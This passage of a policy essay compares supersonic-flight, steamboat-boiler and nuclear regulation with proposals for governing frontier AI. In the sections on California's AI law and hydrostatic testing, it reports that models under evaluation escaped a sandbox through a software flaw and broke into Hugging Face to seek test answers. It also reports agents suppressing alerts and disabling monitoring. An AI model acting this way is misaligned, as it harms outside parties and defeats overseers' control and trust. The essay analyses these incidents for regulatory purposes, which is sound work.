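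Yet many of the members who explained their votes in March 1971 talked mainly about money. Silvio Conte of Massachusetts, a leading Republican opponent, thought the plane would probably be safe for the environment but voted against it because he disliked subsidies and doubted the government would be repaid. David Dennis of Indiana set the environmental arguments aside as too speculative. James Hanley of New York, who had supported earlier requests, now thought other public needs should come first, though he also mentioned the environment. Joel Broyhill of Virginia switched too, citing unanswered environmental questions and the lack of demand.

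Concern about jobs helped persuade some members to support the project. Cotter did not believe that Boeing could sell 300 planes, but he voted for the prototypes because cancellation would put 1,200 to 1,500 people in his area out of work. Lawrence Hogan of Maryland, who had previously opposed the project, came to support it partly because unemployment had risen.

Speeches are imperfect evidence of motive, since a member worried about environmentalist voters could talk about the deficit instead. Bell tried to learn members' motives more directly by sending questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, especially those who had changed sides. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case could have defeated the SST alone. His respondents were answering after the decision, and may have remembered their reasons as more orderly than they were. But his conclusion fits the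 sequence of events. The environmental campaign made the SST a national issue, and the economic case then gave members who cared little about noise or ozone a reason to vote against it.

The March votes were also so close that many things could have changed the result. Seven members of the House or three senators could have reversed their chamber's decision by switching sides. Yates told the House that its members had never voted on the SST by roll call, with their names on record. He also said that every poll showed the public opposed paying for it. The roll call alone may therefore have changed seven votes.

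## What happened to supersonic travel after the vote?

Later events most strongly supported the SST opponents' economic arguments. The opponents were also right about the direction of the effect on ozone, but scientists soon revised the chemistry behind their warnings. Sonic booms led to a ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which the government is only now preparing to replace.

### Nitrogen oxides and ozone

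In March 1971 most scientists who worried about the stratosphere were thinking of water vapour. A bigger threat turned out to be nitrogen oxides, which form in the heat of a jet engine. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen had proposed in 1970 that small natural amounts of these gases destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second step restores the nitric oxide (NO) used in the first, so a single molecule can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

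On the day the House voted against the SST, a Commerce Department panel began a two-day meeting in Boulder, Colorado, on the plane's environmental effects. Two scientists presented a calculation in which a large fleet increased nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere about fivefold but reduced ozone by only 1.8 percent. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, noticed that their calculation made one reaction 10,000 times too fast. When he corrected it, the ozone loss came to 49 percent. Johnston (1981), in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, recalled asking the panel to recognise nitrogen oxides as potentially important, but the panel voted against his motion.

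Johnston's figure was also flawed, because it relied on a new laboratory measurement of a reaction between ozone and a fragment of the water molecule, which later experiments showed was badly wrong. His estimates of ozone loss also ranged from 3 to 50 percent, depending on how he assumed the exhaust spread through the stratosphere. He published his results later in 1971, too late to affect the March votes.

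In autumn 1971, at Congress's request, the Department of Transportation, which had been paying for the SST, set up a research programme called the Climatic Impact Assessment Program. Brida, in a profile of Johnston as a National Medal winner, credits Johnston's paper and lobbying with helping to bring it about. *Pollution of the stratosphere* gives the programme's deadline as the end of 1974. Johnston pointed out that a report written to a fixed deadline describes what scientists know at the time, which may fall short of proof.

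The estimates kept changing after the deadline. A group at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory repeatedly ran the same model of air movement with the same amount of nitrogen oxides, updating only the chemistry and the treatment of sunlight.

| Date of estimate | What the calculation assumed | Change in total ozone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Large SST fleet at about 20 km | −49% | Johnston |
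| 1972 | Livermore's standard emissions | −33% | Johnston |
| 1975 | The same | −10% | Johnston |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | The same | An increase | Johnston |
| 1981 | The same, released at 20 km | About −5% | Johnston |

When the models were predicting an increase in ozone, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues at NASA concluded that fleets of a realistic size should cause no concern. After new laboratory measurements in 1980, the models again predicted a loss.

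Recent estimates are much smaller. Eastham, Fritz and colleagues (2022) modelled a fleet flying at Mach 1.6 (1.6 times the speed of sound) at altitudes of 15 to 17 km, and found an ozone loss of 0.046 percent. A fleet flying at Mach 2.2 and 18 to 20 km burned less fuel in total but destroyed 17 times as much ozone, or about 0.8 percent. Van 't Hoff, Hauglustaine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assessment of the atmospheric and radiative effects of supersonic transport aircraft*, used four models to study about 500 aircraft flying at Mach 2. The average loss was 0.3 percent with engines like those in recent designs, 0.1 percent with cleaner engines, and close to zero for slower aircraft flying lower.

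These results seem to show that the early warnings were wildly exaggerated, but the recent fleets also emit far less. Livermore's standard input was 2,000 molecules per cubic centimetre per second, in a layer one kilometre deep around the whole Earth. That layer has a volume of about 5.1 × 10²³ cubic centimetres, so over a year:

2,000 × 5.1 × 10²³ × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10³⁴ molecules

This is about 2.5 million tonnes counted as nitrogen dioxide, roughly nine times the emissions of Eastham and colleagues' Mach 2.2 fleet. Dividing the 1981 estimate of 5 percent ozone loss by nine gives about 0.6 percent, close to their 0.8 percent. The scaling is crude, but it suggests that scientists' understanding of the chemistry had largely settled by 1981 and that later estimates are lower mostly because they assume smaller or cleaner fleets. Around 1990, calculations for large fleets flying at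 20 to 22 km without special emission controls still gave losses of 15 to 20 percent.

Johnston's estimate of 49 percent was therefore probably much too high, but hundreds of large SSTs with 1970s engines could well have done serious damage. In 1981 he thought nobody could yet prove such a fleet safe or unsafe.

The other atmospheric warning of 1970, that water vapour from SSTs might warm the ground, has also partly held up. Van 't Hoff and colleagues found that water vapour was the largest cause of warming from their Mach 2 fleet, apart from carbon dioxide. Eastham and colleagues could not tell whether their Mach 2.2 fleet would overall warm or cool the planet, because sulphur in ordinary jet fuel forms particles that reflect sunlight.

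### Concorde and the Tu-144

Hardly any market developed for supersonic airliners, though Congress had worried that foreign ones would take it. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft. Only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time. The estimated development cost rose from about £160 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion by the mid-1970s, partly because of inflation, and taxpayers recovered little of it.

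Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973. Oil prices then roughly quadrupled within a year. This was particularly bad for Concorde, which burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying three or four times as many passengers.

Concorde carried passengers from January 1976 until October 2003. One crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and the fleet spent more than a year out of service. Slashdot's *DOT Announces 'Return of Supersonic Flight' For Commercial Airlines* quotes a former British Airways network planner who called London to New York the "only truly profitable" Concorde route. That profit did not have to cover the aircraft's development cost.

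The Soviet Tu-144 did far worse. The Soviet Union built 16, one of which crashed at the Paris air show in June 1973. The aircraft made 55 passenger flights, all between Moscow and Alma-Ata (now Almaty, Kazakhstan), from November 1977 to June 1978.

Neither aircraft is a perfect guide to how Boeing's would have done. Boeing's SST would have carried about three times as many passengers as Concorde, which should have lowered the cost per seat. But its supporters expected to sell at least 300, and Concorde's record makes that number very hard to believe. Fuel use remains a problem for newer designs. Eastham and colleagues estimate that a supersonic airliner flying at Mach 1.6 would burn about five times as much fuel per seat-kilometre as the subsonic fleet, and one flying at Mach 2.2 would burn almost nine times as much.

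### The ban of 1973

The 1971 vote withheld public money from one project, the SST. In 1973 the FAA went further and prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States, however they were funded. Congress could have revived the SST with another appropriation, but the FAA rule would still have barred airlines from flying it supersonically from New York to Los Angeles.

The FAA restated its reasons for the rule in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to replace the rule. Researchers in 1973 could not say how strong a boom people would accept, and the technology of the time could not reliably monitor or control booms. The agency did not object to speed itself, but a speed limit was easy to enforce and avoided both problems. The limit also stopped aircraft that might have flown faster than sound without a boom reaching anyone.

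The FAA could make exceptions for testing, but it has granted only four, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group. They went to the privately built rocket plane SpaceShipOne in 2003, Gulfstream in 2010, Boom Supersonic in 2024 and Hermeus in 2026. Each covers a particular aircraft in a limited test area, so an airline could not use one to run a scheduled service.

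In 1978 the FAA also ruled that supersonic aircraft flying to or from American airports could not let their booms reach the coast. It proposed noise limits for new supersonic aircraft in 1990 but withdrew them four years later, saying it needed more research. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead in setting supersonic standards. The speed limit stayed in place throughout.

### The proposed noise standard

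On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The FAA's proposal would let an operator exceed Mach 1 over land if it showed that overpressure on the ground would stay at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot (psf). The booms over Oklahoma City in 1964 averaged about twelve times that limit, and Boeing's SST would have produced about eighteen times the limit while cruising.

An ordinary supersonic aircraft can meet this limit by a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends into the warmer air near the ground. If the aircraft is not too fast, the shock wave turns back before it reaches the surface. In still air and average conditions, sound travels at about 295 metres per second at cruising height and 340 at sea level. The highest speed that keeps the boom off the ground is therefore about:

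340 ÷ 295 ≈ Mach 1.15

Boom Supersonic demonstrated Mach cutoff with a small test aircraft in February 2025. Its commercial value is much less certain. Cruising 4,000 kilometres takes about 4.4 hours at Mach 0.85, a normal speed for a jet, about 3.3 hours at Mach 1.15, and about 1.9 hours at Mach 2. Flying at Mach 1.15 using Mach cutoff would therefore save passengers a little over an hour, less than half of what Mach 2 would save. Wind and temperature also change along a route, and CEI warns that operators may have to leave large safety margins.

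To fly faster over land, manufacturers would need to make the boom quieter. NASA is testing this with the X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to stop its shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It reached its target speed and altitude on June 12, 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (Ryan, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*). NASA still has to measure how loud the plane sounds from the ground. It then plans to fly the X-59 over several communities and ask residents what they think of the sound.

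Those surveys could finally show how much boom people would tolerate, which the FAA could not determine in 1973. The FAA admits that it still lacks the data to say, and it derived the 0.11 psf limit from measurements of the sound left over after a boom had faded or turned back. The proposal would therefore still prohibit a quiet boom stronger than 0.11 psf, even if nobody minded it. CEI wants the FAA to reconsider the number within three years.

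The timetable has already slipped:

- Trump's order called for repeal by December 3, 2025, as Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* explains. The FAA published its proposal only on July 2, 2026, and took comments until August 17.
- PolicyRisk, which summarised the order, puts the deadline for proposing permanent noise standards at 18 months, or December 6, 2026. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) promised that second proposal before the end of the year.
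- The FAA has until June 6, 2027 to make the permanent standards final.

The second rule matters more to manufacturers because it would cover take-off and landing as well as cruising. The FAA does not expect anyone to apply for approval of a new airliner based on the first rule alone. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) reported in July that a bill to allow supersonic flight whenever no boom reaches the ground was also awaiting action in the Senate. International standards for quiet booms are not due until 2031.

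### Did politics or the market stop supersonic travel?

CEI argues that banning a whole category of activity suppresses experimentation, regardless of what the technology can do. This is a reasonable criticism of the 1973 rule. Designing an airliner costs billions, and a company that cannot sell it for flights across the United States must spread that cost over fewer sales. Investors also had little reason to pay for quieter designs while the law treated quiet and loud aircraft alike.

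The 1971 vote is much harder to blame. Boeing could still have built the plane with private money, but it never did. Governments also supported supersonic travel, and Concorde would not have existed without British and French subsidies.

The low number of test authorisations does not help much in choosing between the two explanations. Companies may have had no aircraft worth testing, or the ban may have discouraged them from designing one. The following evidence is more useful because it comes from places where the American ban did not apply:

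- Airlines could fly supersonically over the oceans throughout this period. London to New York was an ideal route, with many rich business travellers and very little land to cross, yet it supported only a handful of subsidised aircraft. No company replaced Concorde there after 2003.
- The Tu-144 had state funding and permission to fly supersonically over land, and still lasted only seven months in passenger service. This counts for less than Concorde's record because the Tu-144 was so unreliable that its failure says little about demand for a good aircraft.

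Pan American and TWA dropped Concorde two months before the FAA issued its ban, but both airlines could already expect the restriction because of Nixon's 1969 promise about the American SST. Their decision is therefore weaker evidence for the market explanation than its timing suggests.

The evidence strongly suggests that the aircraft Congress stopped would have lost money even with the right to fly over land. Its sonic booms would also have made that right politically difficult to keep. The ban may have done more harm later by delaying smaller, quieter aircraft, but nobody can measure that delay from Concorde's record because Concorde was so loud.

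The new rules will provide a better test, but probably not soon. The FAA assumed, when it estimated the savings from its first rule, that five operators would use it within five years and none in the first two. If companies can meet a permanent noise standard and still cannot sell enough aircraft, the market explanation will look much stronger. Healthy sales would suggest that the speed limit held the industry back for at least some of the past fifty years, but they would not show that Boeing's 1971 design could have succeeded.

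## What do writers on AI conclude from the steamboat laws?

The comparison between steam boilers and computers is older than the debate about frontier AI. Nancy Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made it in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), for programmers whose work was starting to control aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical machines. She thought that engineers in both fields had built powerful machines before anyone understood how they failed. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

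### What engineers did not understand

Steam engineers soon learned how steam behaved in a cylinder, but they knew much less about how pressure built up in boilers, how corrosion weakened them or why they exploded. They fitted safety valves and fusible plugs anyway, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames this partly on ignorance of boilers and partly on designers' assumption that operators would be careful. Many operators had little training, and owners could make more money by overriding the devices.

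Programmers in 1992 had a similar gap in their knowledge. Few researchers were studying why people make programming errors, so nobody could be sure which methods prevented them. Leveson's main example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. Most computerised airliners of the time relied on it. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about:

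3 × (1 ÷ 1,000)² = 3 in a million

If a tenth of each version's errors come from a problem that all three teams get wrong, the chance is at least 1 in 10,000, more than thirty times higher than if the errors were independent. Experiments had already cast doubt on the assumption that errors are independent. The same assumption matters today when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another, since models with similar training may miss the same things.

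Leveson recommended simple designs. A Canadian utility had obtained a licence for a reactor shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, short enough for its engineers to verify. The British equivalent had 100,000 lines and mixed the shutdown system with ordinary controls. Leveson also wanted higher standards of competence, but she warned against laws that require a particular method before anyone has shown that it works.

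The steamboat record suggests that a regulator can manage with less science than this implies. By Leveson's own account, scientists did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1850, yet explosions per person-mile fell sharply from 1853. The Franklin Institute's finding that a gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler was enough to justify a test and a pressure limit.

### S.B. 1047 and the Act of 1838

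*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student note by Keith Lindsey, takes a lesson from each steamboat Act. The 1838 Act failed because it was vague, the 1852 Act improved on it with detailed technical rules, and the 1871 Act added a central authority. Lindsey concludes that AI regulation needs technical expertise, central oversight and rules that can adapt. He also wants it to cover how people use AI, just as the later Acts covered crews and overcrowding.

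He then judges California's vetoed bill, S.B. 1047, by these lessons. He mainly objects that the bill left crucial technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models, just as the 1838 Act left the details of inspection for later.

This parallel is weak, because the 1838 Act gave nobody the job of setting detailed standards. Judges appointed inspectors one at a time, and each inspector decided alone what counted as a sound boiler. In 1852 Congress left some of the standards to the permanent Board of Supervising Inspectors. Mashaw considered the board's ability to revise its rules a main reason the law worked. In this respect S.B. 1047 looks more like the 1852 Act. Lindsey's own request for adaptable rules also depends on delegation, since Congress took fourteen years to replace the 1838 Act and nearly nineteen more to replace the 1852 Act.

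Two of his other criticisms fit the 1838 Act much better. S.B. 1047 relied on developers to assess their own risks, and under the 1838 Act owners arranged and paid for their own inspections. The bill also let developers release a model without a government finding that it was safe. Similarly, the Act let a customs officer license a boat even if the inspector's opinion was unfavourable, a flaw Congress corrected in 1852.

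The bill's cost threshold also has a parallel in the steamboat laws, though Lindsey does not make the comparison. To support the critics' prediction that falling prices would let developers escape the bill, he cites a Center for a New American Security projection that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would drop below the bill's $100 million minimum in about a year and a half. The agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold. The Board of Supervising Inspectors similarly could not regulate freight boats and tugs until Congress changed the law.

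S.B. 1047 would still have covered developers who spent more than $100 million on their newest models, so the gap mattered mainly if cheaper models were dangerous. Lindsey's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which used about 3 percent of the bill's compute threshold and cost about 6 percent of its spending threshold. It still beat leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark. An early draft of the bill covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected.

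The history supports central oversight less than Lindsey suggests. The explosion rate fell under nine supervising inspectors of equal rank, long before the Service had a head office. He writes that steamboat safety needed no massive reform after 1871, but the centralised Service passed the *General Slocum* about a month before it burned. Consistency is a better argument for a central body, because in the 1850s a pilot could need approval from several local boards for one route.

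Detailed rules can also fail, as Lindsey's own British example shows. In 1865 Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines of up to fourteen tons, but it also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s. No agency had the power to revise the rules, and Parliament dropped the flag and raised the speed limit only in 1896.

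### The case for trying first

Frazier reads the same history as a success in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, a 2026 brief for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. He argues that the United States usually let a new technology spread, then addressed proven harms with narrow, adjustable measures, and finally extended the measures that worked to the whole country. He wants the same sequence for AI.

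Frazier's evidence is mostly about what steamboats did for the economy. Sending 100 pounds of goods upstream from New Orleans to Louisville cost $5 in 1815, $2 in 1820 and 25 cents in 1860. Over the same 45 years, the trip shortened from almost three weeks to less than one. Frazier attributes these improvements to constant small experiments by captains and builders, which he thinks stricter early rules might have prevented.

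He admits that fourteen years of preventable deaths followed the 1838 Act. But he misidentifies the Act's mistake, writing that Congress targeted engineers instead of boilers. The Act required boiler inspections every six months, but nobody examined the engineers. His remedies are more persuasive. He would give safety laws expiry dates, require regular reports and state in advance how to judge whether a law is working. Any of these might have exposed the Act's failure sooner.

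Frazier calls it "unknowable" whether stricter steamboat rules would have left the country better off, because they might have raised fares and driven out operators. After the 1852 Act, passenger traffic on the western rivers still grew, from 1.6 billion person-miles a year in 1846–1852 to about 2.6 billion in 1853–1860, while explosions became much rarer. Traffic might have grown even faster without the Act, but inspection did not cripple the trade.

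Boilers on land show what could happen without such a law. Congress passed nothing similar for factory and locomotive boilers, and Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905, compared with 14 in Britain, which by then enforced strict standards. The United States had roughly twice as many people, so its death rate was more than ten times as high, although the number of boilers per person may have differed.

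A further objection is that waiting for proof suits harms that are local and frequent. Commissioner Burke counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people, or about eleven per explosion. Investigators had many wrecks to learn from, and no single wreck threatened the country. Leveson wrote in 1992 that computers might be different, because they were beginning to control systems in which even a few accidents could be disastrous.

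Many AI harms resemble boiler explosions in this way. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the damage is usually limited to a few people, and officials can study many cases before they write a rule. Frazier's approach is reasonable for such harms, but much less suitable for a failure that could spread through thousands of computers before anyone noticed. How far to follow him therefore depends on how likely such failures are, which the steamboat record cannot show.

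### What California enacted after the veto

Governor Newsom signed a successor bill, S.B. 53, in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to tell the state's emergency services office about any "critical safety incident" within fifteen days of discovering it. They do not need the state's approval to release a model.

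California's AI law defines an incident narrowly. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran them on an isolated set of computers whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI's initial account, they inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to their test. The models broke into Hugging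 Face using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

Nobody died, so California's law did not require a report. Steamboat inspectors eventually had better information, because from 1871 Congress required sealed recorders that showed when a boiler had run at dangerous pressure, even if nothing burst. OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Regulators could learn a good deal from those incidents without waiting for someone to die, and Frazier's own call for mandatory reporting would support collecting them.

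### Is AI following the pattern of law after disaster?

Fifteen states responded to the break-in on August 3 by demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California sued on November 16.

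The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

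Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the hack.

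Attorney General Rob Bonta objects to calling the episode a story about rogue AI because he blames the company's culture. Leveson similarly complained that people usually blamed steam explosions on the operator and seldom on the engineer who had designed the machine.

If the state wins, the judge will have to decide what adequate safeguards are. Inspectors in 1838 faced a similar problem, because they had to certify boilers as sound without a definition of "sound". A court can hear experts and take much longer to decide, but its order would bind only OpenAI.

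Congress passed the 1838 Act ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded, and the 1852 Act 33 days after the steamer *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson with at least seventy lives. Nobody is likely to have drafted a 43-section law in 33 days, so the *Henry Clay* disaster probably sped up the Act's passage more than it caused it. Congress moved much more slowly after the Hugging Face break-in. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, noted in mid-November that a comprehensive AI bill had not passed, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

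The closest steamboat precedent may be the *Aetna* explosion of 1824, after which a bill died in Congress. But AI has not followed the steamboat pattern exactly, since California passed S.B. 53 without waiting for a disaster. That law mostly requires disclosure, and rules that could stop a company from releasing or testing a model may still come only after a disaster.

### What would a hydrostatic test for a model be?

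The nearest equivalent to the water test is an evaluation like the one OpenAI was running in July. Inspectors pumped a boiler above its working pressure, and OpenAI similarly removed its models' filters to see what they could do at their most dangerous. A boiler that burst during the water test did little harm, but nothing similar limited the harm OpenAI's models could do once they got out of the sandbox.

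Leveson distinguished between removing a hazard and guarding against it. Fireproof materials remove the danger of fire, while sprinklers only help if they work. A sandbox with one guarded opening is like a sprinkler because it is safe only if the opening has no flaw. OpenAI could have copied the software into the sandbox beforehand and cut the connection altogether. That would have been less convenient, but the models could not have escaped through the service they used.

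A model evaluation also lacks anything like a pressure scale. A boiler that holds at 165 pounds per square inch will hold at 110, barring later damage, because lower pressure puts less strain on the metal. AI tasks have no such order, and a model may behave well on a difficult task and badly on an easy one. Testers therefore have to try a sample of tasks. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is:

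(1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to about 5 percent when p is 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, testers could not rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model doing ten million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones. Mathematical proof would avoid sampling, but Lindsey cites research showing that no efficient general method is known for verifying even some simple properties of neural networks.

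Unlike a boiler, an AI model might also behave differently when it is being tested. California alleges that OpenAI's models hide their misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. According to Boone, the complaint also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A clean test result is weak evidence of safety if the model can tamper with the monitoring. Steamboat inspectors locked a safety valve away from the crew to prevent similar tampering.

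A law that made today's evaluations the official standard of safety could therefore repeat the mistake of the 1838 safety-valve rule, which made boilers more dangerous. Inspectors could more usefully start with the test site, where they could check, without any theory of how a model works, whether the computers have a physical connection to the internet, whether agents can alter the logs, and whether someone outside the company receives the alarms. These checks would not establish that a model is safe to release. For that, researchers would need to find a quantity that inspectors can measure and that, like pressure in a boiler, reliably indicates how close a model is to dangerous failure.

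## Could AI development be licensed or kept secret as nuclear research was?

Steamboat inspectors examined boats that owners were already free to build. Nuclear law went further by requiring companies, after 1954, to get the AEC's permission before they started building a reactor. From 1946 it also let the government treat a private scientist's ideas as secret. Some writers want both powers for AI. The two proposals face different objections because a licence would control what a developer may build or release, while secrecy would control what a researcher may tell other people.

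### Approval before training or release

Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how American courts would probably treat each proposal. Under their version of licensing, which they call approval regulation, a company could need the government's consent before it trains a model, before it publishes the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that are needed to run the model), and before it lets customers use the model over the internet.

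Proposals to license AI development draw on three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, the manufacturer's right to produce it. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from the laboratory through human trials to monitoring after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues separate permits for building and operating a reactor, and requires built-in protection against accidents. For AI, that protection would include keeping computers off the internet and preventing anyone from copying out the model's weights.

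The comparison with reactors works better for release than for training. The AEC could learn from the plans for an unbuilt reactor how much heat it would produce and how close it would be to a city. Developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it after training, so officials considering a training permit could judge little beyond the company's precautions. Approval at these three points would also not cover internal testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence would need conditions on what a company does with a model before release.

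### Showing that the risk is low enough

The AEC granted permits on "reasonable assurance" of safety, which left the commissioners to decide how much risk was too much. A stricter regulator could set a figure and make the developer show that the risk is below it. The NRC has a benchmark of this kind, about one accident with serious damage to a reactor's core in every 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate the risk by working through each chain of failures that could cause such an accident. If a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that chain contributes:

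(1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 in 100,000 a year

Estimating the probability of a reactor accident requires long records of how often pipes, pumps and valves fail, and a fairly complete list of the ways a reactor can lose its coolant. AI developers have no comparable records or list. A regulator who required such an estimate for an AI system today would have to refuse every applicant or accept numbers that nobody could check.

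OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something similar without a figure. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Leaving out a figure avoids false precision, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as proof.

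### Compute thresholds and the small-reactor exemption

A workable licensing law has to exempt most people. In 1946 Congress exempted research facilities too small to make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. A compute threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in S.B. 1047, would exempt smaller AI projects in the same way. Both rules use a physical quantity as a proxy for danger, and officials can measure it before any harm occurs.

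A reactor's heat output worked well as a proxy for its plutonium production because physics fixed how much plutonium a given amount of heat would produce. Later bombs needed less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb, but a 0.1-megawatt natural-uranium reactor would have taken about 82 years to produce even half the amount used in that bomb.

AI training has no such constant. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Mark and Scher think these trends could eventually let people develop AI without huge data centres. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would then take, in 2029:

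10²⁶ ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 3 percent of the threshold. The Center for a New American Security projected that 10²⁶ operations would cost $31 million in 2029. At that rate, the smaller training run would cost about $1 million.

A fixed threshold would still catch most new leading models, because the largest developers use the same improvements to build more capable models. It would miss cheaper models that match them a few years later. This matters little if the main danger is losing control of the most capable model in the world, but it matters a great deal if the main danger is that many people could get help with a biological weapon. Congress could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more and more universities and small companies.

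The AEC's limit was also easier to enforce. The agency owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, so it knew who had significant amounts. Private companies, by contrast, own most of the chips used for AI.

### Amodei's outline and its critics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. His sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause but outlines a law based on five principles:

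- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.
- The law would control the pace at which the most capable models advance.

VandeHei and Allen report that the audits would be independent and that the government could block training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

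Under the 1954 Act's licensing system, a company could not build without a permit, so a project could not start until officials acted. If the government only had a power to block, a company could go ahead unless officials objected in time. That would be risky with an agency as overworked as the AEC became in the late 1960s.

The proposed 90-day wait is short compared with nuclear construction permits, which took a year or more, but long for AI companies. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had adopted an experimental 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days on its own could therefore lose most of its lead, which is a good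 argument for making the rule compulsory.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would gain from rules their smaller rivals could not afford. He argues that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A high compute threshold would exempt those models, which would largely meet his objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those people can download and alter. Congress could not satisfy both Sacks and those advocates with one threshold.

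Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, objects that Amodei has too much at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to the September essay, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also rejected Amodei's comparison between voluntary outside monitoring and bank supervision, because bank regulators can rely on serious government penalties. The request for legal powers in the November outline partly meets this objection. Nuclear history supports Karpf's concern more than Sacks's. The AEC's clearest failures came from wanting the industry to succeed, as when it overrode its own safety advisers to permit the reactor near Detroit.

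### Liability on the Price-Anderson model

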